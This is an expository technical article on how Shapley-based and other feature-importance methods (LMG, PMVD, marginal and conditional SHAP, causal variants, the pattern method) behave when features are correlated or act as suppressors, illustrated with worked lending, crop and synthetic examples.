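Shapley values can hide an important feature when the data contain copies of it. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider an outcome that depends only on x₁, with coefficient β, in a data set with d identical columns, including x₁. If x₁ has variance 1, each column has a Shapley value of β²/d, so every column looks unimportant when d is large. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this "correlation distortion" and reject the claim that Shapley values eliminate it.

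Copying a feature does not change its group's total share if the group is uncorrelated with every feature outside it. Setting r = 0 in the formula gives x₂ a share of 0.50 for any number of copies. Coleman lists this among the general properties of LMG, stating that when groups of regressors are uncorrelated with each other, the shares in each group add up to the R² of that group alone.

The group's total also stays the same if the analyst defines the group beforehand and treats it as a single player. In the example, x₁ and its copy then enter together, and the group and x₂ receive 0.50 each. A related rule, the Owen value, also divides the group's total among its members. It averages over only the orders in which the members enter consecutively, which gives x₁ and its copy 0.25 each. *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit according to Shapley and Owen values* (Huettner and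 Sunder, 2012) recommends the Owen value when the regressors come in predefined groups.

This qualifies the earlier prediction that grouping correlated features would repair their attributions. Grouping exact copies before fitting gives the same regression contribution as adding up their separate contributions afterwards, but the two methods give different LMG shares. The copies' combined share is 0.50 if they are grouped beforehand and 0.65 if their shares are added afterwards. Grouping beforehand works well when the groups are obvious, such as the indicator columns for one categorical variable. It is harder with moderately correlated features, because the analyst has to choose the group boundaries and the shares depend on that choice.

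### Should a zero coefficient mean a zero share?

Statisticians disagree about whether the unused x₂ should have a share of 0.405. Barry Feldman argued in 2005 that a regressor with a coefficient of zero is spurious and should have a share of zero, a requirement known as exclusion. Grömping accepts exclusion when the purpose is prediction, since the regressor contributes nothing once the others are available, but argues that exclusion can be wrong when the purpose is to decide where to intervene.

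Grömping's argument rests on two causal models that imply the same regression. In a simplified, made-up version, rain raises soil moisture, and soil moisture alone determines crop yield. In a regression on both, rain has a coefficient of zero, although more rain would increase the yield. The number of mushrooms in the field depends on soil moisture but does not affect the yield. If it replaces rain in the regression, its coefficient is zero too. If rain and mushrooms each have a correlation of 0.9 with soil moisture, LMG gives either one a share of 0.405, while a rule with exclusion gives it zero. Neither rule can distinguish the two cases, because doing so requires causal knowledge that the regression does not contain.

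Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, acknowledge that crediting unused variables is controversial but want a method to allow it. They study an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race was not among its inputs, but other inputs may act as proxies for race. A method with exclusion, which gives unused variables no credit, could not reveal this.

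Feldman's alternative, proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), averages a feature's gains over all orders, as LMG does, but gives some orders more weight. An order's weight is proportional to one divided by the product of the amounts of explainable variance still missing after each step except the last. Orders that start with the strongest features therefore count most. In one of Grömping's examples, the coefficients are 4, 1 and 0.3, and neighbouring regressors have a correlation of 0.5. The order from largest to smallest coefficient gets 83% of the weight, compared with one sixth under LMG. If a coefficient is zero, all the weight goes to orders in which that feature comes last and adds nothing.

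For two standardised features, PMVD divides the explained variance in proportion to the squared coefficients. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) extends the method, as PME, to nonlinear models. It also proves a version of the formula that covers features the model does not need. In the copied-feature example, this version gives x₂ a share of 0.50 and each copy 0.25. It puts all the weight on orders in which one of the two copies comes last, so the extra column no longer reduces x₂'s share.

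Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, regard it as a serious flaw that Shapley-based measures can give inactive features positive shares. They give the example y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, and x₂ is independent of both. The Shapley effect of x₃ is 0.2028, while its PME is 0.0000005.

PME assumes that the features determine the output exactly, but in noisy data an inactive feature usually appears to have a small effect. Cho and Joseph's method, PRIME, therefore selects the active features first, calculates PME for those alone and sets the other shares to zero. Selection also saves computation, because only subsets of the selected features need evaluating. In simulations with 5 active features out of 100, PRIME's selection step identified exactly the right set more often than the lasso and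 three other methods.

The theory behind PRIME assumes that a unique smallest set of features predicts as well as the full set. An exact copy of x₁ breaks this assumption, because the copy and x₂ together predict as well as x₁ and x₂ do. A selection step that keeps only one of the two identical features gives the other a share of zero, much as the lasso does, and the data give no reason to prefer either one.

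Verdinelli and Wasserman question the Shapley axioms. They ask why a feature's importance should depend on how it performs in every submodel, when most submodels predict poorly, and why the importances should add up to a total. They recommend a modified version of LOCO (leave out covariates), which is the increase in prediction error when the analyst drops a feature. Plain LOCO is zero for any feature with an exact copy. The modified version divides LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features do not predict. In a linear model the result is the squared coefficient, so it does not depend on the correlation among the features, but its estimate is as variable as the coefficient's.

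### Stability from sample to sample

Grömping's formulas for two regressors show how LMG shares relate to coefficients. For two standardised features,

φ₁ − φ₂ = (1 − r²)(β₁² − β₂²)/Var(y)

The same relation holds for estimates from a sample. Correlation inflates the variance of the coefficients, but the factor 1 − r² shrinks the difference between the shares. In the four-applicant samples, where loan and repayment have equal true coefficients, the results are:

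| Measure (loan, repayment) | True value | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 1 and 1 | 2.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 and 2.5 |
| LMG share of explained variance | 50% and 50% | 58% and 42% | 42% and 58% |
| PMVD share of explained variance | 50% and 50% | 96% and 4% | 4% and 96% |

The LMG shares change far less than the coefficients, but their ranking still reverses. With two features, the difference between the shares equals the difference between the squared standardised coefficients multiplied by 1 − r². Because 1 − r² is positive, the feature with the larger share always has the larger standardised coefficient in absolute value, and the two rankings reverse in exactly the same samples. Switching from coefficients to LMG therefore doesn't help an analyst who only wants to know which of two correlated features matters more.

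The factor 1 − r² that makes the swings smaller also shrinks real differences. Suppose the two true coefficients are close but not equal. When r rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the sampling error of the difference in explained variance falls by about 59%, but the true difference falls by 87%. The difference therefore becomes harder to detect, as does the difference between the coefficients themselves.

In Vanhove's simulated data, the two features have true coefficients of 0.4 and 1.9. If the features were uncorrelated, LMG would assign 4% of the explained variance to the weaker feature and 96% to the stronger one. At a correlation of 0.98, it assigns them 49% and 51%, even with unlimited data. PMVD assigns 4% and 96% at either correlation, but its estimates depend on the squared coefficients and vary with them.

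Grömping compared LMG and PMVD in simulations with four regressors and 500 samples per setting. In most settings, LMG shares varied most when the correlations were close to zero, the opposite of the pattern for coefficients. PMVD shares varied distinctly more than LMG shares when the correlations were positive, and slightly less in most cases when they were moderately negative. PMVD shares were very stable for regressors whose true coefficient was zero. Grömping also observed that PMVD tends to separate strong regressors from weak ones more clearly in real applications, but this has not produced more statistically significant differences because the estimates are noisier.

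Grömping concludes that PMVD is necessary when exclusion is essential, but that LMG is preferable for causal questions, where its near-equal shares reflect uncertainty about which feature drives which. That interpretation is reasonable, but neither near-equal LMG shares nor the near-equal coefficients that ridge regression produces are evidence that the features have equal effects.

Analysts often compute bootstrap confidence intervals for the shares by recalculating the shares on many resampled versions of the data. In some of Grömping's simulations, such intervals for LMG missed the true share up to about twice as often as they should. Even an accurate interval reflects only sampling error. The fall from 0.50 to 0.35 in the copied-feature example does not come from sampling, so the interval around 0.35 could be very narrow even though the share depends on the presence of a redundant column.

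## Explaining a fixed model when its inputs are correlated

Once a model is trained, correlation among its inputs no longer changes the function it computes, but it can change the explanation, depending on how the attribution method treats inputs that vary together. The effect is easy to see in a linear model with two inputs, where the common methods all reduce to short formulas.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP for a linear model

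Suppose that the model is

f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

and that the inputs are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of r. SHAP credits x₁ with the average change in the expected output when x₁ becomes known, over the two possible orders:

φ₁ = ½[v(x₁) − v(none)] + ½[v(x₁, x₂) − v(x₂)]

Here v is the expected output when only the inputs in brackets are known. When only x₁ is known, marginal SHAP fills in x₂ with values that average 0, while conditional SHAP uses values that average rx₁. The same holds with x₁ and x₂ swapped.

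| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | b₁x₁ | b₁x₁ + rb₂x₁ |
| x₂ | b₂x₂ | b₂x₂ + rb₁x₂ |
| Both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

Putting these values into the formula gives:

- Marginal SHAP: φ₁ = b₁x₁ and φ₂ = b₂x₂
- Conditional SHAP: φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂) and φ₂ = b₂x₂ − (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

The correlation r does not appear in the formulas for marginal SHAP, but conditional SHAP transfers attribution proportional to r from one input to the other. In both versions, the attributions add up to the prediction.

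The four risk formulas from the lending example show how much this matters. For an applicant with a loan of 1 and a repayment of 1, all four give a score of 2. With r = 0.9, the attributions are:

| Formula | Marginal SHAP (loan, repayment) | Conditional SHAP (loan, repayment) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × loan | 2 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| 2 × repayment | 0 and 2 | 0.9 and 1.1 |
| loan + repayment | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
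| 3 × loan − repayment | 3 and −1 | 1.2 and 0.8 |

Marginal SHAP reproduces each model's coefficients, while conditional SHAP gives nearly the same explanation for all four models. When the two inputs have equal values, the difference between their attributions under conditional SHAP is 1 − r times the difference under marginal SHAP, or 0.1 times here. The difference keeps its sign, so loan still ranks first for 2 × loan and second for 2 × repayment.

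Conditional SHAP can move the attributions of correlated inputs further apart than marginal SHAP does. Under the model loan + repayment, an applicant with a loan of 2 and a repayment of 1.5 has marginal attributions of 2 and 1.5, but conditional attributions of 2.225 and 1.275. A loan of 2 predicts a repayment above 1.5, so learning the actual repayment after the loan lowers the expected score.

### Credit for an input that the model ignores

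If b₂ = 0, the model ignores x₂. Marginal SHAP then gives x₂ nothing, but conditional SHAP gives it (r/2)b₁x₂. Under the formula 2 × loan, three applicants with a loan of 1 all have a score of 2, yet their conditional explanations differ:

| Repayment | Credit to loan | Credit to repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

In the last row, a low repayment suggests a small loan, so the expected score is −1.8. Learning the loan size then raises the expected score by 3.8, compared with 2 when the loan size is learned first. The average increase is 2.9.

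This local credit is closely related to the share of variance that Shapley effects give an unused feature. If the output is x₁, the credit to x₂ is rx₂/2. The covariance of that credit with the output is r²/2, which is the Shapley effect of x₂.

Chen and colleagues show the same behaviour in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), so BMI had a marginal SHAP value of zero. Conditional SHAP credited BMI because it is correlated with the model's inputs, and gave the other features less credit than when BMI was left out of the explanation. An analyst can therefore change a conditional explanation by adding a column the model does not use.

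### Gradients, integrated gradients and LIME

For the same linear model, gradient-based methods agree with marginal SHAP or recover the coefficients:

- The gradient is (b₁, b₂) at every point.
- Input times gradient is b₁x₁ for the first input and b₂x₂ for the second, the same as marginal SHAP.
- Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also gives b₁x₁ and b₂x₂, because the gradient is the same all along the path.
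- LIME fits a linear model to predictions that are already linear, so it recovers b₁ and b₂, provided that its altered copies vary the two inputs separately and its fit includes no penalty.

The attributions agree with marginal SHAP only when the baseline is the input's mean, μ₁, because marginal SHAP gives b₁(x₁ − μ₁).

Permutation importance also ignores the correlation in this case. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear least-squares model, a feature's expected importance depends only on its squared coefficient and its variance. None of these methods splits credit between correlated features unless the model gives weight to both. If training put all the weight on loan, they credit only loan. If training produced 3 × loan − repayment, the gradient-based methods and LIME use the negative coefficient unchanged, while permutation importance loses the sign and gives loan nine times the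 importance of repayment.

### Nonlinear models and inputs outside the data

A linear model follows the same formula everywhere, so evaluating it on artificial inputs causes no problems. A nonlinear model may behave differently on inputs unlike its training data, and the training data do not constrain its behavior there.

Suppose that repayment is an exact copy of loan, and a model computes

g = loan, plus 10 if loan exceeds repayment by more than 2

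The extra 10 never applies to a real applicant, so on every record g equals loan. Take an applicant for whom both inputs are 2. If only the loan is known, marginal SHAP draws repayments from other applicants. Half of these are below 0 and trigger the extra 10, which raises the average output to 7. If only the repayment is known, almost no loan is large enough to trigger it, and the average output is 0. The attributions are therefore

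- loan: ½(7 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 4.5
- repayment: ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 7) = −2.5

For the plain model f = loan, marginal SHAP gives 2 and 0. The two models agree on every applicant in the records, so their marginal SHAP values differ only because the method also evaluates the models on combinations of inputs that no recorded applicant has. Conditional SHAP gives 1 and 1 for both models. Integrated gradients from zero gives 2 and 0 for both, because the straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) happens to stay on the data.

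Hooker and Mentch tested how real learning methods behave where training data are scarce or absent. They simulated ten features with known linear effects on the target, with the first two either independent or correlated at 0.9, and trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear regressions on 2,000 cases. When all features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for every method. When the first two were correlated, permutation importance for both the forests and the networks ranked them above three other features with the same true coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient 20% larger. The ranking for linear regression did not change. In a variant where the correlated pair had weaker effects, a larger sample removed the error at low correlations, but at high correlations some of it remained even with 5,000 cases.

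A smaller simulation showed why, using a target that depended only on x₁ and an irrelevant feature, x₂, that had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The forests learned to ignore x₂ where they had data, but their predictions varied with x₂ in the empty corners because each tree used an average from whichever end of the data its splits happened to reach. For neural networks, the problem was that predictions in the empty corners varied greatly from one trained network to the next.

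These results do not fully separate correlation's effect on the explanation from its effect on the forest itself. Hooker and Mentch point out that the forest splits more often on two features that rise together, because their combined signal is stronger. Some of the extra importance may therefore describe the fitted model correctly.

An experiment in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) separates the two effects better because it compares two explanations of the same model. The synthetic dataset had 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden binary variable. In the remaining 1%, the first five features took the opposite value, which made these points outliers. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, identified every outlier correctly. An explanation counted as wrong if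 those five features did not have the five largest attributions. Marginal SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP was wrong far less often. Marginal SHAP failed because it mixes features from different points, which breaks the correlations and creates new outliers. It then measures the detector's response to these new outliers.

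Saliency and LIME only partly avoid extrapolation, although Hooker and Mentch say they avoid it because they work close to the actual input. If the data lie in a narrow band, LIME's altered copies of the input can fall outside it. Saliency uses partial derivatives, which describe a small step off the band, so the four lending formulas have gradients of (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (3, −1) at the same real applicant. Saliency can also miss a sudden change in the output if no observed case lies near it.

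Hooker and Mentch recommend three alternatives to standard permutation importance: drawing the feature's new values from its distribution given the other features, dropping the feature and retraining (as LOCO does), or shuffling it and retraining. In their simulations, the rankings from these methods largely agreed. All of them require at least one additional model, and all tend to give correlated features less importance than their coefficients suggest. Borgonovo and colleagues propose further replacements, including knockoffs, synthetic features that imitate the correlations among the real ones.

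### Estimating conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs only if the analyst can estimate how the unknown features depend on the known ones. It needs this estimate for every subset of features, and 14 features have 16,384 subsets.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed several ways to do this:

- The Gaussian method assumes that the features are jointly normal and draws the unknown ones from the resulting conditional distribution.
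- The copula method keeps each feature's observed distribution and uses a normal distribution only for the dependence between them.
- The empirical method takes the unknown features from training cases that resemble the explained case on the known features. A bandwidth sets how similar they must be, and a very large bandwidth leads back to marginal SHAP.
- A combined method uses the empirical approach for subsets of up to three known features and one of the other two for larger subsets, where close matches are rare.

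Aas and colleagues compared these methods with Kernel SHAP, a standard program that computes marginal values. In a simulation with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the new methods came closer to the true conditional values as soon as the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features and a tree-based model, the average errors were:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
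|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (marginal) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

TreeSHAP, a fast version for tree models, was supposed to account for some dependence between features, but here it did no better than Kernel SHAP. Frye and colleagues also found that its attributions roughly followed the marginal values.

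The methods also gave conflicting results on real data. Aas and colleagues explained a mortgage-default model with 28 features that summarise customers' bank accounts. For one customer, one method gave a positive attribution to a feature measuring how much the credit account fluctuated, and the other gave it a negative one. Kernel SHAP had evaluated the model on account histories far outside the range of the training data.

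Another approach uses regression to estimate the expected output directly, without simulating the unknown features. For each subset of known features, the analyst regresses the model's outputs on those features. This requires the model's outputs only for real training cases. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared regression with simulation methods. The Gaussian method was generally the most accurate when the data were normally distributed, but did worse on skewed data. Regression did comparatively well at high correlations, especially when it had a similar form to the model being explained. It was also fast once trained. In one experiment with eight features, the Gaussian method took almost nine seconds per explanation, while the best regression method produced 250 explanations in half a second after less than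 two minutes of training.

The number of regressions grows exponentially with the number of features, which limits the choice of regression method. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) addressed this with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a data set as context and makes predictions without further training, so one network can handle every subset of features.

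The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so both papers measure how well the estimated values of feature subsets predict the model's full output. Lower scores are better, but the lowest possible score is unknown and is not zero.

| Data set | Features | Average correlation | Marginal | Best regression in the 2023 comparison | Best TabPFN regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (continuous features) | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
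| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult (census income) | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The marginal method does worst by far on the abalone data, where the features are mostly measurements of size and weight and are very highly correlated. On the Adult data, the best regression took 35 days of processor time to explain 162 predictions. TabPFN in its fastest setting scored nearly as well and took about 11 hours on a graphics card. On the wine data, where the explained model is a random forest, TabPFN achieved only about a fifth of the best method's improvement over the marginal method's score, so Olsen and Christensen are too generous in describing TabPFN as only slightly worse where it does not come first.

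Frye and colleagues tested estimates of the conditional averages on survey data with ten yes-or-no features, few enough to calculate the averages directly from matching respondents. The best possible error was 0.0436. A neural network that learned the values of all subsets at once came close, at 0.0441, while marginal filling had an error of 0.0634.

In *Corr-SHAP*, El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by replacing each unknown feature with its expected value under a normal distribution, and by sampling fewer subsets of highly correlated features. They report that the resulting attributions vary less and agree closely with those of Kernel SHAP. Filling in expected values gives exact conditional SHAP values for a linear model with normal inputs, but not for the tree-based models in their experiments, because such a model's output at the average input generally differs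 from its average output. Close agreement with Kernel SHAP is also weak evidence of accuracy on correlated data, since Kernel SHAP computes marginal values.

### The dispute over the value function

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but Kernel SHAP approximates these with marginal expectations. Researchers have since disagreed about which kind is the right one to use.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version. They distinguish an applicant's actual loan from the number entered into the lender's program. The actual loan and repayment may affect each other or have a common cause, but the entered numbers are the only causes of the program's output. To find the effect of one number, an analyst should set it to a value and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as marginal SHAP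 does. Conditional SHAP instead uses the output expected after observing that value, which mixes the effect of the loan with the effects of the inputs correlated with it.

Janzing and colleagues' main example is a model that outputs x₁ and does not use x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁. Conditional SHAP gives half of the credit to x₂. As with Shapley effects, this does not violate the dummy axiom, but they argue that users want to know whether the model depends on x₂.

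Frye and colleagues defend the conditional version partly to avoid extrapolation and partly because conditional SHAP gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all real cases. Nobody can therefore change the explanation by rewriting the model in a way that preserves its predictions on those cases. They demonstrated this with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty on using sex directly, which produced a second network that made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, although the second network's other inputs still carried information about sex. The conditional explanations of the two networks were similar.

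They also show that if a model predicts the true probabilities, conditional SHAP describes how informative each feature is about the outcome itself. To check this, they trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten survey features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional explanation of the one forest trained on all ten features.

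Giving the same explanation to models that agree on the data also hides how they differ on other inputs. The four lending formulas disagree sharply about an applicant with a large loan and a small repayment, but conditional SHAP hardly distinguishes the formulas for a typical applicant, and it doesn't distinguish them at all when the two inputs are exact copies. A lender that plans to offer longer terms, and so lower repayments for the same loan, needs to know which formula it has.

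The accuracy experiments cannot settle the dispute because each measures how well a method estimates a chosen quantity, not whether that quantity is the right one to estimate. Janzing and colleagues found marginal SHAP more accurate on linear models, but they defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the input's difference from its mean, which is the formula for marginal SHAP in those models. Aas and colleagues found conditional methods more accurate because they defined the correct attribution as the conditional Shapley value.

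Chen and colleagues hold that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested both versions on two practical tasks. The first used a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they changed up to ten features to their average values, in the order that SHAP ranked them. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This follows largely from the set-up, because the model was linear on the scale they measured, and in a linear model a marginal SHAP value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The result is still relevant if applicants can really change one feature at a time.

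The second task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response. The gene measurements were real and came from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues trained a lasso model, and conditional SHAP found more of the true genes than marginal SHAP because it also credited genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. Marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

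The case b₂ = 0 supports the view that the choice of method should depend on the explanation's purpose. Marginal SHAP's zero credit suits a refused applicant. Conditional SHAP's nonzero credit helps a biologist whose model happened to drop the causal gene, although it will also credit correlated genes that do nothing. An auditor may want to use both methods, because marginal SHAP shows whether the model uses a person's sex and conditional SHAP shows whether its output carries information about sex. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also answer the second question.

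How serious extrapolation is also depends on the purpose of the explanation. If an applicant could really apply for a large loan with a small repayment, it is legitimate to evaluate the model on that combination, however little training data supports it, because the output is the score the applicant would receive. The same reasoning cannot justify evaluating the model on a pregnant man or a random mixture of two handwritten digits, because the model will never receive those inputs in use.

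### Causal variants

Janzing and colleagues deliberately ignore how the features affect each other in the world. Aas and colleagues mention two causal variants of SHAP that take these effects into account. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in separate work, use conditional filling but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Causal Shapley values, from Tom Heskes and colleagues, average over all orders but fill in the unknown features with the values they would take if someone set the known ones.

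The earlier crop example shows how they differ. Suppose that a model predicts yield as b₁x₁, where x₁ is soil moisture, and ignores a second feature x₂. That feature could be rainfall, which raises soil moisture, or the number of mushrooms, which soil moisture raises. It could also be a feature that shares an unrecorded common cause with soil moisture. With standardised normal features and linear effects, the credit to x₂ is:

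| Method | x₂ affects x₁ (rain) | x₁ affects x₂ (mushrooms) | Common cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | (r/2)b₁x₂ | (r/2)b₁x₂ | (r/2)b₁x₂ |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | rb₁x₂ | 0 | (r/2)b₁x₂ |
| Causal Shapley values | (r/2)b₁x₂ | 0 | 0 |

Both causal variants distinguish rain from mushrooms, which neither marginal nor conditional SHAP can do. They differ when x₁ and x₂ share a common cause. There is then no causal order between the two features, so asymmetric Shapley values reduce to conditional SHAP. Causal Shapley values give x₂ no credit, since changing x₂ would not change x₁.

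The correlation is the same in all three columns, so the analyst must supply the causal structure. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a more recent variant, makes the same point in its subtitle, *Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context*. However, this causal knowledge is often missing for data with many features.

In the lending example, the causal structure is fairly clear, because a larger loan causes a larger repayment if all loans run for the same term. Suppose the model is 2 × repayment and an applicant has a loan and a repayment of 1, with r = 0.9. Marginal SHAP assigns the loan 0, causal Shapley values assign it 0.9, and asymmetric values 1.8. The nonzero values reflect a real option for the applicant, because borrowing less would lower the repayment and therefore the score, even though the model does not use the loan amount.

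## Features that help prediction but carry no signal

A model can depend heavily on a suppressor variable, a feature that has no relation to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in a correlated feature. Unlike a sign flip due to sampling noise, a suppressor's weight persists in larger samples because the best possible model uses the suppressor.

### A feature that only removes noise

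Stefan Haufe and colleagues gave a minimal example in 2014. The target z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature measures the target with some noise η, and the other measures only the noise:

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

Since x₂ is independent of z, x₂ alone predicts z no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so the best weights are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The suppressor, x₂, therefore has a weight equal in magnitude to that of the informative feature, x₁. If the noise has variance 1, R² is 0.5 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 1 with both.

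Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts for age. The model then gives age a weight even though older people are no more likely to have the disease. In photographs, background pixels can help a model in the same way by showing how bright the lighting was.

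A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature, depending on the units. If x₂ recorded the noise at half its size, its weight would be −2. When an analyst standardises two features and fits them by least squares, the suppressor's weight is always smaller. Ignoring signs, it equals the informative feature's weight multiplied by the correlation between the two features, which is 0.71 in Haufe's example.

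Splitting a weight between duplicate features can reverse that order. If the data contain two copies of x₁, ridge regression with a very small penalty gives each copy a weight of 0.5 and x₂ a weight of −1. On the standardised scale, the absolute values are 0.71, 0.71 and 1, so x₂ ranks first even though it carries no signal.

### What each method reports

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the output of common explainable AI (XAI) methods for a more general version of the example, in which the two features have partly correlated noise. The table applies the methods to Haufe's original version. For attributions that vary from case to case, the table uses z = 1 and η = −2, so x₁ = −1, x₂ = −2 and the model correctly outputs 1.

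| Method | x₁ (informative) | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| LIME | proportional to 1 | proportional to −1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −1 | 2 |
| Marginal SHAP | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| Pixel flipping (rise in mean squared error when the feature is set to zero) | 2 | 1 |
| Pattern (covariance of the feature with the output) | 1 | 0 |
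| Marginal plot (expected output given this feature alone) | −0.76 | 0 |

Most of the methods that credit x₂ do so because they change it while holding x₁ fixed. In the data, a different noise value would have changed both x₁ and x₂, and the output would have stayed the same.

Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation but still credits the suppressor, x₂. Learning x₂ first leaves the expected output at 0. Learning it second raises the expected output from −0.76 to 1, because x₁ = −1 alone suggests the wrong class and the noise measurement corrects this. Conditional SHAP gives x₂ half of this increase. A marginal plot gives x₂ no credit because it only shows the expected output when one feature is known.

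Pixel flipping is also a common test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Here an explanation that credits the suppressor would score better, so the test cannot reveal the problem. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would reverse a decision, involve the suppressor too. The nearest point on the decision boundary is (−1.5, −1.5), and reaching it means changing both features by the same amount.

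Permutation importance can also be positive when no feature helps prediction. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* gives the example of the model x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are identical and unrelated to the target. The model outputs 0 for every real case, but shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3. The error rises only because shuffling makes the model extrapolate to cases where x₁ and x₂ differ, whereas removing a true suppressor makes predictions on real cases worse.

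### The pattern method

Haufe and colleagues proposed the pattern in 2014 as a remedy. A model's weights describe how to extract the target from the features. The pattern describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each feature, which for a linear model f with a single output is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f)

In the example, the output is z and the suppressor is η, so their covariance is zero. Brain-imaging researchers use this method to interpret models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, reports the covariance between each connection and the predicted score instead of the regression weights.

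However, the pattern reveals little about the particular model. Least squares leaves errors uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so Cov(xⱼ, f) equals Cov(xⱼ, y), which an analyst could calculate without fitting a model. The pattern also gives nonzero values to features that the model does not use. If standardised loan and repayment have a correlation of 0.9, the lending formula 2 × loan has a pattern of 2 for loan and 1.8 for repayment. The formula 3 × loan − repayment has a similar pattern of 2.1 and 1.7. The pattern does not split the shared effect between correlated features, because each gets credit for nearly all of it, but the values do not add up to the prediction.

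### Shapley shares of R²

Shapley values based on R² can give the suppressor either a positive share or none. The result depends on whether the analyst fits a new model for each subset of features, as LMG does, or keeps the full model and sets the missing features to their averages:

| Features available | R² after refitting | R² of the full model with missing features set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
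| x₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share of x₁ | 0.75 | 1 |
| Shapley share of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

With refitting, x₂ adds nothing to R² when it enters first and 0.5 when it enters second, so its share is the average, 0.25. Without refitting, x₂ has a weight of −1 in both orders. When it enters first, there is no x₁ for it to correct, so the predictions are worse than always predicting the average, and R² falls by 1. When it enters second, R² rises by 1, so the two changes cancel and its share is 0.

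Wilming and colleagues also find that the suppressor's share is zero without refitting. With refitting, they find a slightly negative share, but only because they scale the full model's weights to unit length. The zero without refitting holds for any linear least-squares model, because each feature's share equals Hoffman's product of its coefficient and its correlation with the target, and a suppressor's correlation with the target is zero. This contradicts the objection in *cc-Shapley* that the zero depends on Wilming and colleagues' example and on a particular approximation. In nonlinear models, the share may not be zero.

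### A linear benchmark with 64 features

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suppressors also mislead explanations when there are many features. For each of five signal strengths, it used 100 synthetic data sets of 1,000 images. Each image had 8 × 8 pixels and belonged to one of two classes. The class signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A random distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A model could therefore use the upper-right pixels to cancel the distractor in the upper left.

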